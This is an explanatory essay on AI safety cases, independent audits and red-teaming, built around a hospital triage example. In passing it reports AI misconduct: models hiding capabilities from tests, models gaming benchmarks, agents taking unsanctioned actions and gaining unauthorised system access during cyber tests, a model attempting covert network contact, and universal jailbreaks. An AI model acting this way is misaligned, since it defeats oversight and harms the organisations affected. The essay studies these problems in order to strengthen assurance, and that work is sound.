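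The top claim can be false even if all four sub-claims are true. For example, a slow hospital network might delay each ranking by twenty minutes, which none of the four covers. If the reviewer is 90 per cent confident that the sub-claims leave out nothing important, the 60 per cent falls to 54 per cent.

The 54 per cent figure measures how far this argument supports the claim, not the chance that the tool is safe. The tool may still work perfectly well in rural hospitals. The figure also depends on numbers that the reviewer more or less guessed, and *Defeater Cards* cautions that people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour. The arithmetic is more useful for finding the weakest part of a case than for deciding whether to certify.

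In practice, sub-claims also affect one another. The accuracy and equal-treatment claims rely on the same trial, so a mistake in how the hospitals recorded outcomes would weaken both. Good human fallback makes inaccuracy less dangerous, so the company might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate tool if nurses caught most of its errors. But nurses probably check an accurate tool less carefully, so the company should not count the full benefit of both accuracy and human fallback.

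### Safety cases for frontier AI

A narrow top claim is hard to write for a general-purpose model. Buhl and colleagues sketched an early example of a safety case for such a model, one that anyone with a free account can use, and concentrated on catastrophes. The case's objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year.

Their sketch relies on an inability argument, which says that the model could not cause such a disaster even if it tried. The developer would proceed roughly as follows:

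1. Identify the ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. Consult experts to set "red lines", levels of capability that the model would have to reach before it could cause serious harm.
3. Test the model, and bring in outside red-teamers, to show that it stays below every red line.
4. Leave a margin for improvements after release, such as better prompts and software tools. The sketch allows for a year of these, and the developer must prepare a new case once the margin has gone.

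Buhl and colleagues offer this safety case as an illustration and don't claim it would be sufficient. The case would probably not meet its objective, because expert opinion and test scores can't establish a frequency of one in ten million per year. They could support a looser claim that catastrophe is unlikely, which is closer to what developers now publish.

Developers also have safety frameworks, general policies that set capability thresholds and the precautions that go with them. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must both show that a model complies with its developer's framework and explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough, since the developer chose the threshold.

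The inability argument gets weaker as models improve. A more capable model may cross a red line, and the evidence deteriorates even before that happens, because a test that the model has nearly mastered no longer shows how far it is from the danger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes this problem at Anthropic, which became less confident in its assessment of automated AI research as its task-based tests began to saturate. By then its Claude models were writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its products. A low score also proves little if a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do.

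Once a developer can't argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, it has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. Current documents often combine these arguments. Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5 as able to help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons, so it could no longer rely on inability for that danger. It could still do so for automated research, because it judged the model nowhere near able to replace its scientists and engineers. When Anthropic deployed Claude Fable 5.1, it kept the previous version's biological safeguards and again judged the model well below its human researchers.

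Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case in form. Its analysis of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight numbered claims. Among them are the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report as 186 pages long and its sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons, the other two subjects, as less formal.

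In its report, Anthropic supports its claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. It says some of these show only that misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if each would catch problems that the others miss. But if they would all miss the same problem, such as a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, Anthropic would be counting much the same evidence several times.

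The report also raised Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is a good sign that a company lets bad news change the main conclusion it publishes. But a regulator can't tell from a word like "low" how much risk remains or at what point the company should stop.

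Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in such arguments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted copy of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places. METR was more critical of the argument about automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence for this part. The flaw was in the reasoning, and it would have been harder to find if Anthropic had provided only test results without an explicit argument.

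### Whether the case shapes the system

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think most safety cases for frontier AI are safety cases in name only. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Writers on frontier AI instead concentrate on the decision to release, and justify a finished model by reporting that nobody could find a serious problem with it.

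Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development. A test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. They also argue that the record of safety cases in other industries, which proponents cite as a reason to use them for AI, is irrelevant if the AI version leaves out the methods those industries relied on.

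Their alternative begins with a list of hazards. The developer tries to eliminate each hazard, then makes any that remain less likely or less severe, and records the remaining risk and who has accepted it. The triage company might realise during design that nurses will sometimes leave the blood pressure blank. It could then build a tool that does not rank a patient without a reading and calls for a nurse instead. If the company started its safety case after finishing the tool, it would discover the same problem in a test and be tempted to call it rare.

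Feakins and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for a frontier model. Knowledge useful for weapons enters a model with its training data, and the developer can't remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

That last decision is difficult when the possible harm is human extinction. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the severity is practically infinite, then even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk and no model could pass. Feakins and colleagues would avoid this by using the British test of reasonable practicability. That makes a decision possible, but if the developer decides when further precautions cost too much, it is weighing its own money against everybody else's lives. A regulator would have to make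 that judgement or at least check it.

The criticism is partly a matter of emphasis. Buhl and colleagues chose deployment as their main example, but they also say that developers can use a safety case to decide whether to begin a training run and to track safety throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but consider them too brief. A stronger reply to the criticism is that aircraft engineers know which design choices make a wing strong, whereas nobody yet knows which training choices reliably make a model safe. This is partly why developers rely heavily on testing the finished model, and starting the safety case earlier would not give them that knowledge. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI. Their sample case is also a sketch, so it doesn't show that their approach would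 produce safer models.

Anthropic's pilot report on misalignment risk (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out in late October 2025 and assessed the models the company had deployed as of that summer. Such a report can inform the next release, but it comes too late to shape the models it describes.

OpenAI has since moved towards making safety cases earlier, although not in direct reply to the York critique. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) gives the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation has to cover the training and how developers contain the model and monitor its behaviour.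 Developers would, for example, use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, so the safety work would change the model as well as describe it. If nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

These guidelines would answer much of the criticism if OpenAI followed them consistently. The company was still putting them into practice when it published them. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

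### Confirmation bias and the loss of a Nimrod

An older objection, which applies to safety cases in every industry, is that someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has raised it for years. Favarò and colleagues summarise her concern as a tendency for safety cases to include only favourable information, often because their authors assemble them after the work is finished. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show how a system could become dangerous.

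The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some thirty years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger of fire. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety", a term from the review.

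Nimrod shows that confirmation bias can ruin a safety case, even with lives at stake and experienced engineers at work. But Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident, so the failure doesn't show that the method is worthless. He wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that authors would start by thinking about danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it, and a new name would probably not have helped people who had already made up their minds.

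The same dispute has arisen in AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports rather than safety cases, because arguing for safety harms people's thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so his objection applies to the shallow version that they also criticise. They are right about the ideal, but the engineers on the Nimrod case had the same ideal available and fell short of it, and a regulator has to plan for the safety cases that companies will actually write.

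A developer can assign someone to argue against the safety case. Bu reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, another team member looks for holes in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. This is better than asking people to doubt their own safety case, although everyone involved still works for a company that wants the run to continue. The triage company might similarly pay an emergency nurse a bonus for every serious defeater that the engineers' first answer doesn't resolve.

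Waymo tries to limit bias by publishing its method for building a safety case, which lets outsiders criticise the approach before they know the results. The 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues describes examining the credibility of the argument from the top down and of the evidence from the bottom up, then checking whether the company has done what it describes. But the paper does not contain the safety case itself, so a reader cannot tell whether unfavourable results are missing. An outside auditor has since examined Waymo's programme.

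There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues reviewed the literature and found few empirical studies of their effectiveness. Most practitioners think safety cases work, and Britain recognises them as good practice. But practitioners who have spent years writing safety cases are not neutral, and the Nimrod engineers probably approved of theirs too. Better evidence is hard to collect because the disasters are rare, so an industry might go a decade without one even if its safety cases were poor. Industries that adopt safety cases also often tighten their inspections at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate.

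It is easier to measure whether reviewers notice a bad safety case than to measure how many accidents safety cases prevent. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of safety cases, such as a missing hazard or a trial on the wrong patients, and count how many the reviewers find. A regulator that relies on safety cases ought to know how often reviewers miss such faults.

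## How an auditor reviews the safety case

There is no agreed standard procedure yet for auditing an AI safety case. Brundage and colleagues say that standards for outside assessment of AI companies are at an early stage, and that developers can heavily influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. But auditors in older industries work in roughly the same order whatever the product, and a review of the triage tool would probably follow that order too.

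### From scope to decision

| Step | What the auditor works from | What the step produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agree scope and criteria | The application, the law and any relevant standards | A plan that names the system version, its use and the pass marks |
| 2. Check independence | Financial and personal ties between the audit team and the developer | Signed declarations, or a different team |
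| 3. Read the case | The safety case and technical documents | A map of which claims depend on which evidence |
| 4. Challenge the argument | The map of claims | A list of possible defeaters, the most damaging first |
| 5. Trace claims to raw evidence | Trial records, logs and training data | Confirmed results, or discrepancies |
| 6. Interview staff | The discrepancies and the written procedures | An account of what people do in practice |
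| 7. Repeat or commission tests | The system itself and the open defeaters | The auditor's own results |
| 8. Record failures | Findings from every earlier step | A list of unmet requirements, with evidence for each |
| 9. Hear the developer | The draft findings | Factual corrections, repairs or new evidence |
| 10. Decide | The final findings | Refusal, a certificate with conditions, or approval, with reasons |

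A mistake in agreeing the scope can make a careful audit useless. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", in which the auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the overall risk. They describe four kinds, all of which could happen with the triage tool. The company might submit its standard version for audit while supplying a riskier customised one to a hospital chain. It might change a threshold after the audit. The ranking might be sound, but a hospital's screen might show only the first ten patients. Or hospitals might log in securely while any of the company's engineers could alter the model unnoticed.

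The auditor should also fix its criteria before it sees any results, including what counts as "critically ill" and how many errors are too many. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. That fits slightly awkwardly with a safety case, because the developer chooses the argument. It helps if the regulator sets the error limit, because then neither the developer nor the auditor can change it after seeing the results.

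The independence check covers the people who will do this review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a typical condition, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

A safety case for a triage tool is easier to review than one for frontier AI. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught a model to game them. If she is right, an auditor of a frontier model would spend much of the review working out what the developer is claiming.

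An auditor can also reject an argument while agreeing with its conclusion. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work.

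If a safety case lacks evidence, the certifier should refuse the certificate until the developer adds it. The developer has to show that its system is safe, and an auditor that filled the gaps itself would be reviewing its own work.

METR also caught a simpler mistake, in which Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. Developers catch auditors' mistakes too, which is why they see the draft findings. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct facts without influencing conclusions, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has corrected a fact or influenced a conclusion. METR addressed this by publishing both its original review and an updated one that allowed for Anthropic's planned changes. METR (2026) had done the same with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately so that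 readers can compare the two and see what changed.

### How an auditor finds a defeater in the triage case

The triage company claims that its tool places no more than 2 in 1,000 critically ill adults outside the urgent group. The trial results show that the tool misplaced 12 of 12,000 critically ill adults, or 1 in 1,000. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit, which allows for chance, is about 1.6 in 1,000, below the regulator's limit.

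The auditor asks the six hospitals for their own counts of arrivals during the trial and finds 2,400 more people than in the company's data. In an interview, the company's statistician explains that the team left out anyone who went home before a doctor saw them, because nobody had recorded what happened to them. The trial protocol allows this exclusion.

The omission would have removed some of the tool's worst mistakes from the data, because patients whom the tool ranks low wait longest and are therefore the most likely to give up and leave.

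So far this is only a possible defeater. The auditor has the company trace the missing patients through ambulance, hospital and death records. It finds that 100 of them were critically ill, and that the tool had placed 15 of those outside the urgent group. The total is now 27 errors among 12,100 patients, or 2.2 in 1,000, so the trial no longer supports the claim.

What happens next depends on the company's response:

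- **Refusal.** The company argues that people who leave are not its responsibility, or promises to look into them after launch. The auditor refuses the certificate and gives its reasons, and the company can apply again when it has a better tool.
- **A certificate with conditions.** The company discovers that 13 of the 15 had head injuries, which can seem minor for hours. It proposes that nurses rank all head injuries themselves. Leaving out the 600 critically ill patients with head injuries, the tool made 14 errors among 11,500 patients, or 1.2 in 1,000. The auditor certifies the tool for other adults only, and requires the company to trace everyone who leaves early.
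- **Approval.** Suppose instead that the records had shown only 2 misplaced patients among the 100. The total would have been 14 in 12,100, again about 1.2 in 1,000. The auditor would record the objection and why it failed, and would accept the claim as written.

The auditor should be suspicious of the second outcome, because any developer can improve its tool's score by excluding the patients it handled worst after seeing the results. A good medical explanation makes the exclusion more credible, but a new trial without head injuries would be better evidence. Conditions also have little effect if nobody checks them. A busy department might let the tool rank head injuries anyway unless the software blocks it.

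### What the auditor needs to see

The auditor found the missing patients because it could compare the company's data with the hospitals' records. It might not have noticed them from the trial report alone.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Giving METR access had therefore exposed a gap in Anthropic's search before METR had read the transcripts.

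Brundage and colleagues describe several kinds of access that an auditor of frontier AI may need:

- **The model.** At a minimum, the auditor must be able to send it inputs and read its outputs without tight limits. Some claims require access to the model's internal workings, or permission to modify it. The auditor may also need a version without safeguards, to see how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.
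- **Training records.** These include samples of the training data and accounts of how the company used its computing power, since a large unexplained gap could mean an undisclosed model.
- **Logs and decisions.** Incident reports, meeting notes and records of release decisions show whether the company followed its own rules.
- **Staff.** Interviews help the auditor learn how people make decisions in practice and how much to trust the documents.

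An auditor cannot read everything, so it should choose its own samples. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. An auditor that can withhold a certificate gives the company a reason to hand over the logs, whereas a voluntary reviewer can do little more than report the refusal.

Companies have good reason to worry about such access, since a leak could help a competitor or let criminals steal a model. Auditors can reduce the risk by working at the company's offices or on its monitored computers, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. They can also divide the information among themselves so that few people see all of it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased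 model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its system to answer them. Brundage and colleagues favour secure test environments that protect the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with OpenMined's PySyft software, though only on small systems that were not in production.

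Some information will still be too sensitive to publish. The auditor can then give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a shorter version. Somebody independent should read both. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, which let METR judge whether the redactions would mislead the public.

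### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company deserves. The feasibility estimates below date from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What it could still miss | Feasible |
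| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to one system and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, plus documents and interviews | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
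| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and constant monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks built into the hardware | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

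Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of frontier AI reach at least AAL-1, and that the few companies with the most advanced systems aim for AAL-2 soon. Their dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and they suggest that countries might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI.

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release looks much like AAL-1. METR had access to the model for ten business days, received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one employee (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

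A company's written answers can be useful to an auditor. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI completed for GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, but their reliability depends on the people who wrote them.

Both AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, which is a large assumption for a regime meant to avoid relying on the company's word. It is probably acceptable for the triage tool, because the company does not control the hospital logs and death records that can be used to check its claims. A frontier developer, however, holds most of the important evidence about its own models, so a certificate based on an AAL-2 audit would mean that the developer appears careful, provided that it is honest.

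The higher levels also extend the review from single systems to the whole company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a modest version of this, assessing the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. A review of one public model would miss much of that danger, because a company may use a stronger model for months before selling it, or never sell it.

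### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The most detailed recent example of an outside review is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, which covers a section of Anthropic's August 2026 report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

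The review was part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic shared a private version of its report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and internal measurements from training. METR also interviewed researchers, but it did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected.

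Part of the disagreement was about wording. The public version of Anthropic's report described a significant speed-up in research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was true on that estimate, but only someone who had seen both versions could know how close the figure was to two.

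The METR team was divided over its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Brinsa recounts, most members judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. In the main analysis, scores on a combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

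The benchmark figures were only part of the evidence, and outsiders can't check most of the rest. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

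Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He suggested that Congress ask for the full version. A certification law could avoid the problem by requiring that the regulator automatically receive the unredacted report. This would keep trade secrets from competitors without making METR the only outside judge of the evidence.

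The terms of such reviews have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review from October that relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

By then Anthropic had announced closer access for later work. Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article for a Japanese news site, that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

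That is far better access than most AI auditors have had, but METR still can't stop a release. Its verdict on the July models also came nearly four months after the date it covered. A certifier would have to reach its conclusion before deployment, while the developer waited and probably lost money every week.

### Certifying a process and certifying a system

METR examined an argument about particular models. When the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme in 2025, it instead examined how Waymo produces and manages its safety case.

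Waymo says TÜV SÜD's audit lasted several months and also covered its remote assistance programme. TÜV SÜD reviewed the company's written policies for creating claims, finding evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed several team members to check that they followed the policies consistently. It concluded that the safety case programme followed all the guidance in an industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases and satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for systems and software assurance.

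These findings are good evidence that Waymo has an orderly method and uses it, but weak evidence that its cars are safe. An auditor can confirm that every claim has supporting evidence and a person responsible for it without deciding whether the evidence proves the claim. Waymo's account of the audit includes no crash rates or driving tests, and no judgement by TÜV SÜD that the remaining risk is acceptable. The audit covers much the same topics as the method that Favarò and colleagues published, so readers now have better reason to trust that method, but they still need other sources to learn how safely the cars drive.

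The remote assistance audit examined the service more directly. Waymo's cars can request information from a human agent in unusual situations, and TÜV SÜD spent several days on site watching the operation, so it could see whether the agents followed the policies. But the finding covered training and practice, not how often the agents' advice leads to a bad outcome.

A process certificate covers how a company works, and a system certificate covers a specific version of a product. For the triage tool, a process auditor would ask whether the company has a procedure for patients missing from its trial data and whether staff follow it. A system auditor would count the missing patients and find out what happened to them.

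Process certificates are attractive for AI because they can remain useful through many software updates, while a system certificate may be out of date after the first. They also reward habits that prevent mistakes in future products. But a process audit can miss flaws in a procedure that staff follow correctly. The triage company's statistician did what the trial protocol allowed, so a process auditor who thought the protocol reasonable would have found nothing wrong.

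Under the EU AI Act's procedure for outside assessment, the notified body has to approve both the quality management system and the individual AI system. A certificate for the triage tool should also cover both, and should list which results the auditor reproduced and which it took from the company. A hospital could then see whether anyone outside the company had tested the version it was about to install.

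## What red-teaming adds and what it cannot show

In its trial, the triage company recorded how its tool ranked ordinary patients whose details nurses had entered as usual. A red team instead looks for the entries that would cause the most harm, and uses each result to decide what to try next.

### Benchmarks, exploration and targeted attacks

A benchmark tests every system on the same fixed set of inputs and scores the answers in the same way. This makes systems easy to compare, but testers cannot follow up a suspicious answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the freedom to adapt to a particular system as a key advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks.

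OpenAI used both methods on GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety report it published with the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The fixed test consisted of hostile prompts that attacker programs had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models did worse on it, as OpenAI expected. In the adaptive test, attackers could read each answer and change their strategy over several turns. This is closer to what a determined person would do than the fixed test, which mostly measures resistance to attacks developed against older models.

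Red-teaming can also be open-ended, with testers looking for any kind of harm. This is useful early on because it can reveal a hazard that the safety case left out. But it is a poor basis for a certificate, because it is hard to say what finding no failures would mean if nobody has defined a failure. The triage company might let nurses experiment with the tool for a week, add whatever they discover to its list of hazards, and only then commission a test with a definite target.

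### How to set up a test for a certificate

The auditor first needs a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. For the triage tool, it would include a tired nurse who mistypes, a patient who exaggerates, and an intruder on the hospital network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's threat model for cyberattacks, which concentrates on three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking.

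OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many forbidden requests. This focus is sensible, but every threat model leaves something out, and a developer may prefer to leave out the attacker it can't stop. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most AI experts ignore insiders and that most testing is in English. Both gaps would matter in a hospital, where one of the developer's engineers might alter the tool, or a hurried translation might turn "crushing chest pain" into "sore chest".

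Red-teaming results also depend on who the testers are and what they can see. Two emergency nurses and a software tester would find different faults from three security specialists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the result significantly. Testers often get more information than a real attacker would have. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside testers read the reasoning of its safety monitor and see in real time how its filters had labelled each message. This access helps testers find faults quickly, but a jailbreak they find in three hours might therefore take a criminal much longer.

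Realistic tests can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives AI agents open internet access and disables some safety filters to see what the agents can do. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An auditor that tests agents needs strong isolation, even if that makes the tests less realistic.

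The time budget matters because attackers can try again. In its adaptive tests of Astra, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. If a safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A high average score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many attempts an attacker gets.

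The auditor sets the pass criterion for red-teaming in advance, as it does its other criteria. The triage tool might pass if, in two weeks, the red team finds no realistic entry or combination of entries that moves a critically ill adult out of the urgent group without a warning.

Severity grading separates nuisances from failures that should block a certificate. OpenAI first measured how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked in Astra, then how much it damaged the model's abilities. A jailbreak is less serious if it leaves the model unable to write working code. In a hospital, the grade might depend on how ill the misplaced patient is, how easily the error could happen by accident, and whether the nurse would notice.

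After a failure, the developer repairs the system and the team tests it again. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI found by automated search succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks before repairs and on none afterwards. But a repair may stop one attack and not similar ones, so the retest needs new attacks as well as old ones. When OpenAI tried earlier jailbreaks and systematic variations of them on Astra, none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. Its search for new techniques found jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

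### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent. For small *p*, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If an auditor enters 3,000 randomly chosen past patients into the triage tool and finds no dangerous ranking, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. That still allows up to 1,000 dangerous rankings in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

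*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of language models. The table gives the chance that a faulty system produces no failures. The two smaller sample sizes come from existing public benchmarks.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
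| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Public benchmarks are therefore quite good at detecting common failures and nearly useless for rare ones. A disputed case from October 2026 illustrates the bottom row. Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the Canadian AI company Cohere saw a Chinese model try to send a test payload to a server in Beijing. Cohere observed this less than once per 100,000 calls, and the model behaved normally when researchers repeated the prompt. Critics called the experiment flawed and pointed out that Cohere sells competing models. Whether or not the critics are right, a test with 3,000 trials would have had at most a 3 per cent chance of catching a failure that rare.

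The trials also have to be independent, and test prompts seldom are. Red teams usually write a few templates and vary them, so a system that handles one version will probably handle the next. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If the auditor's 3,000 patients were 25 slightly different versions of each of 120 patients, a correlation of only 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 880 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1 to roughly 0.34 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but it is a good reason to distrust large, round test counts.

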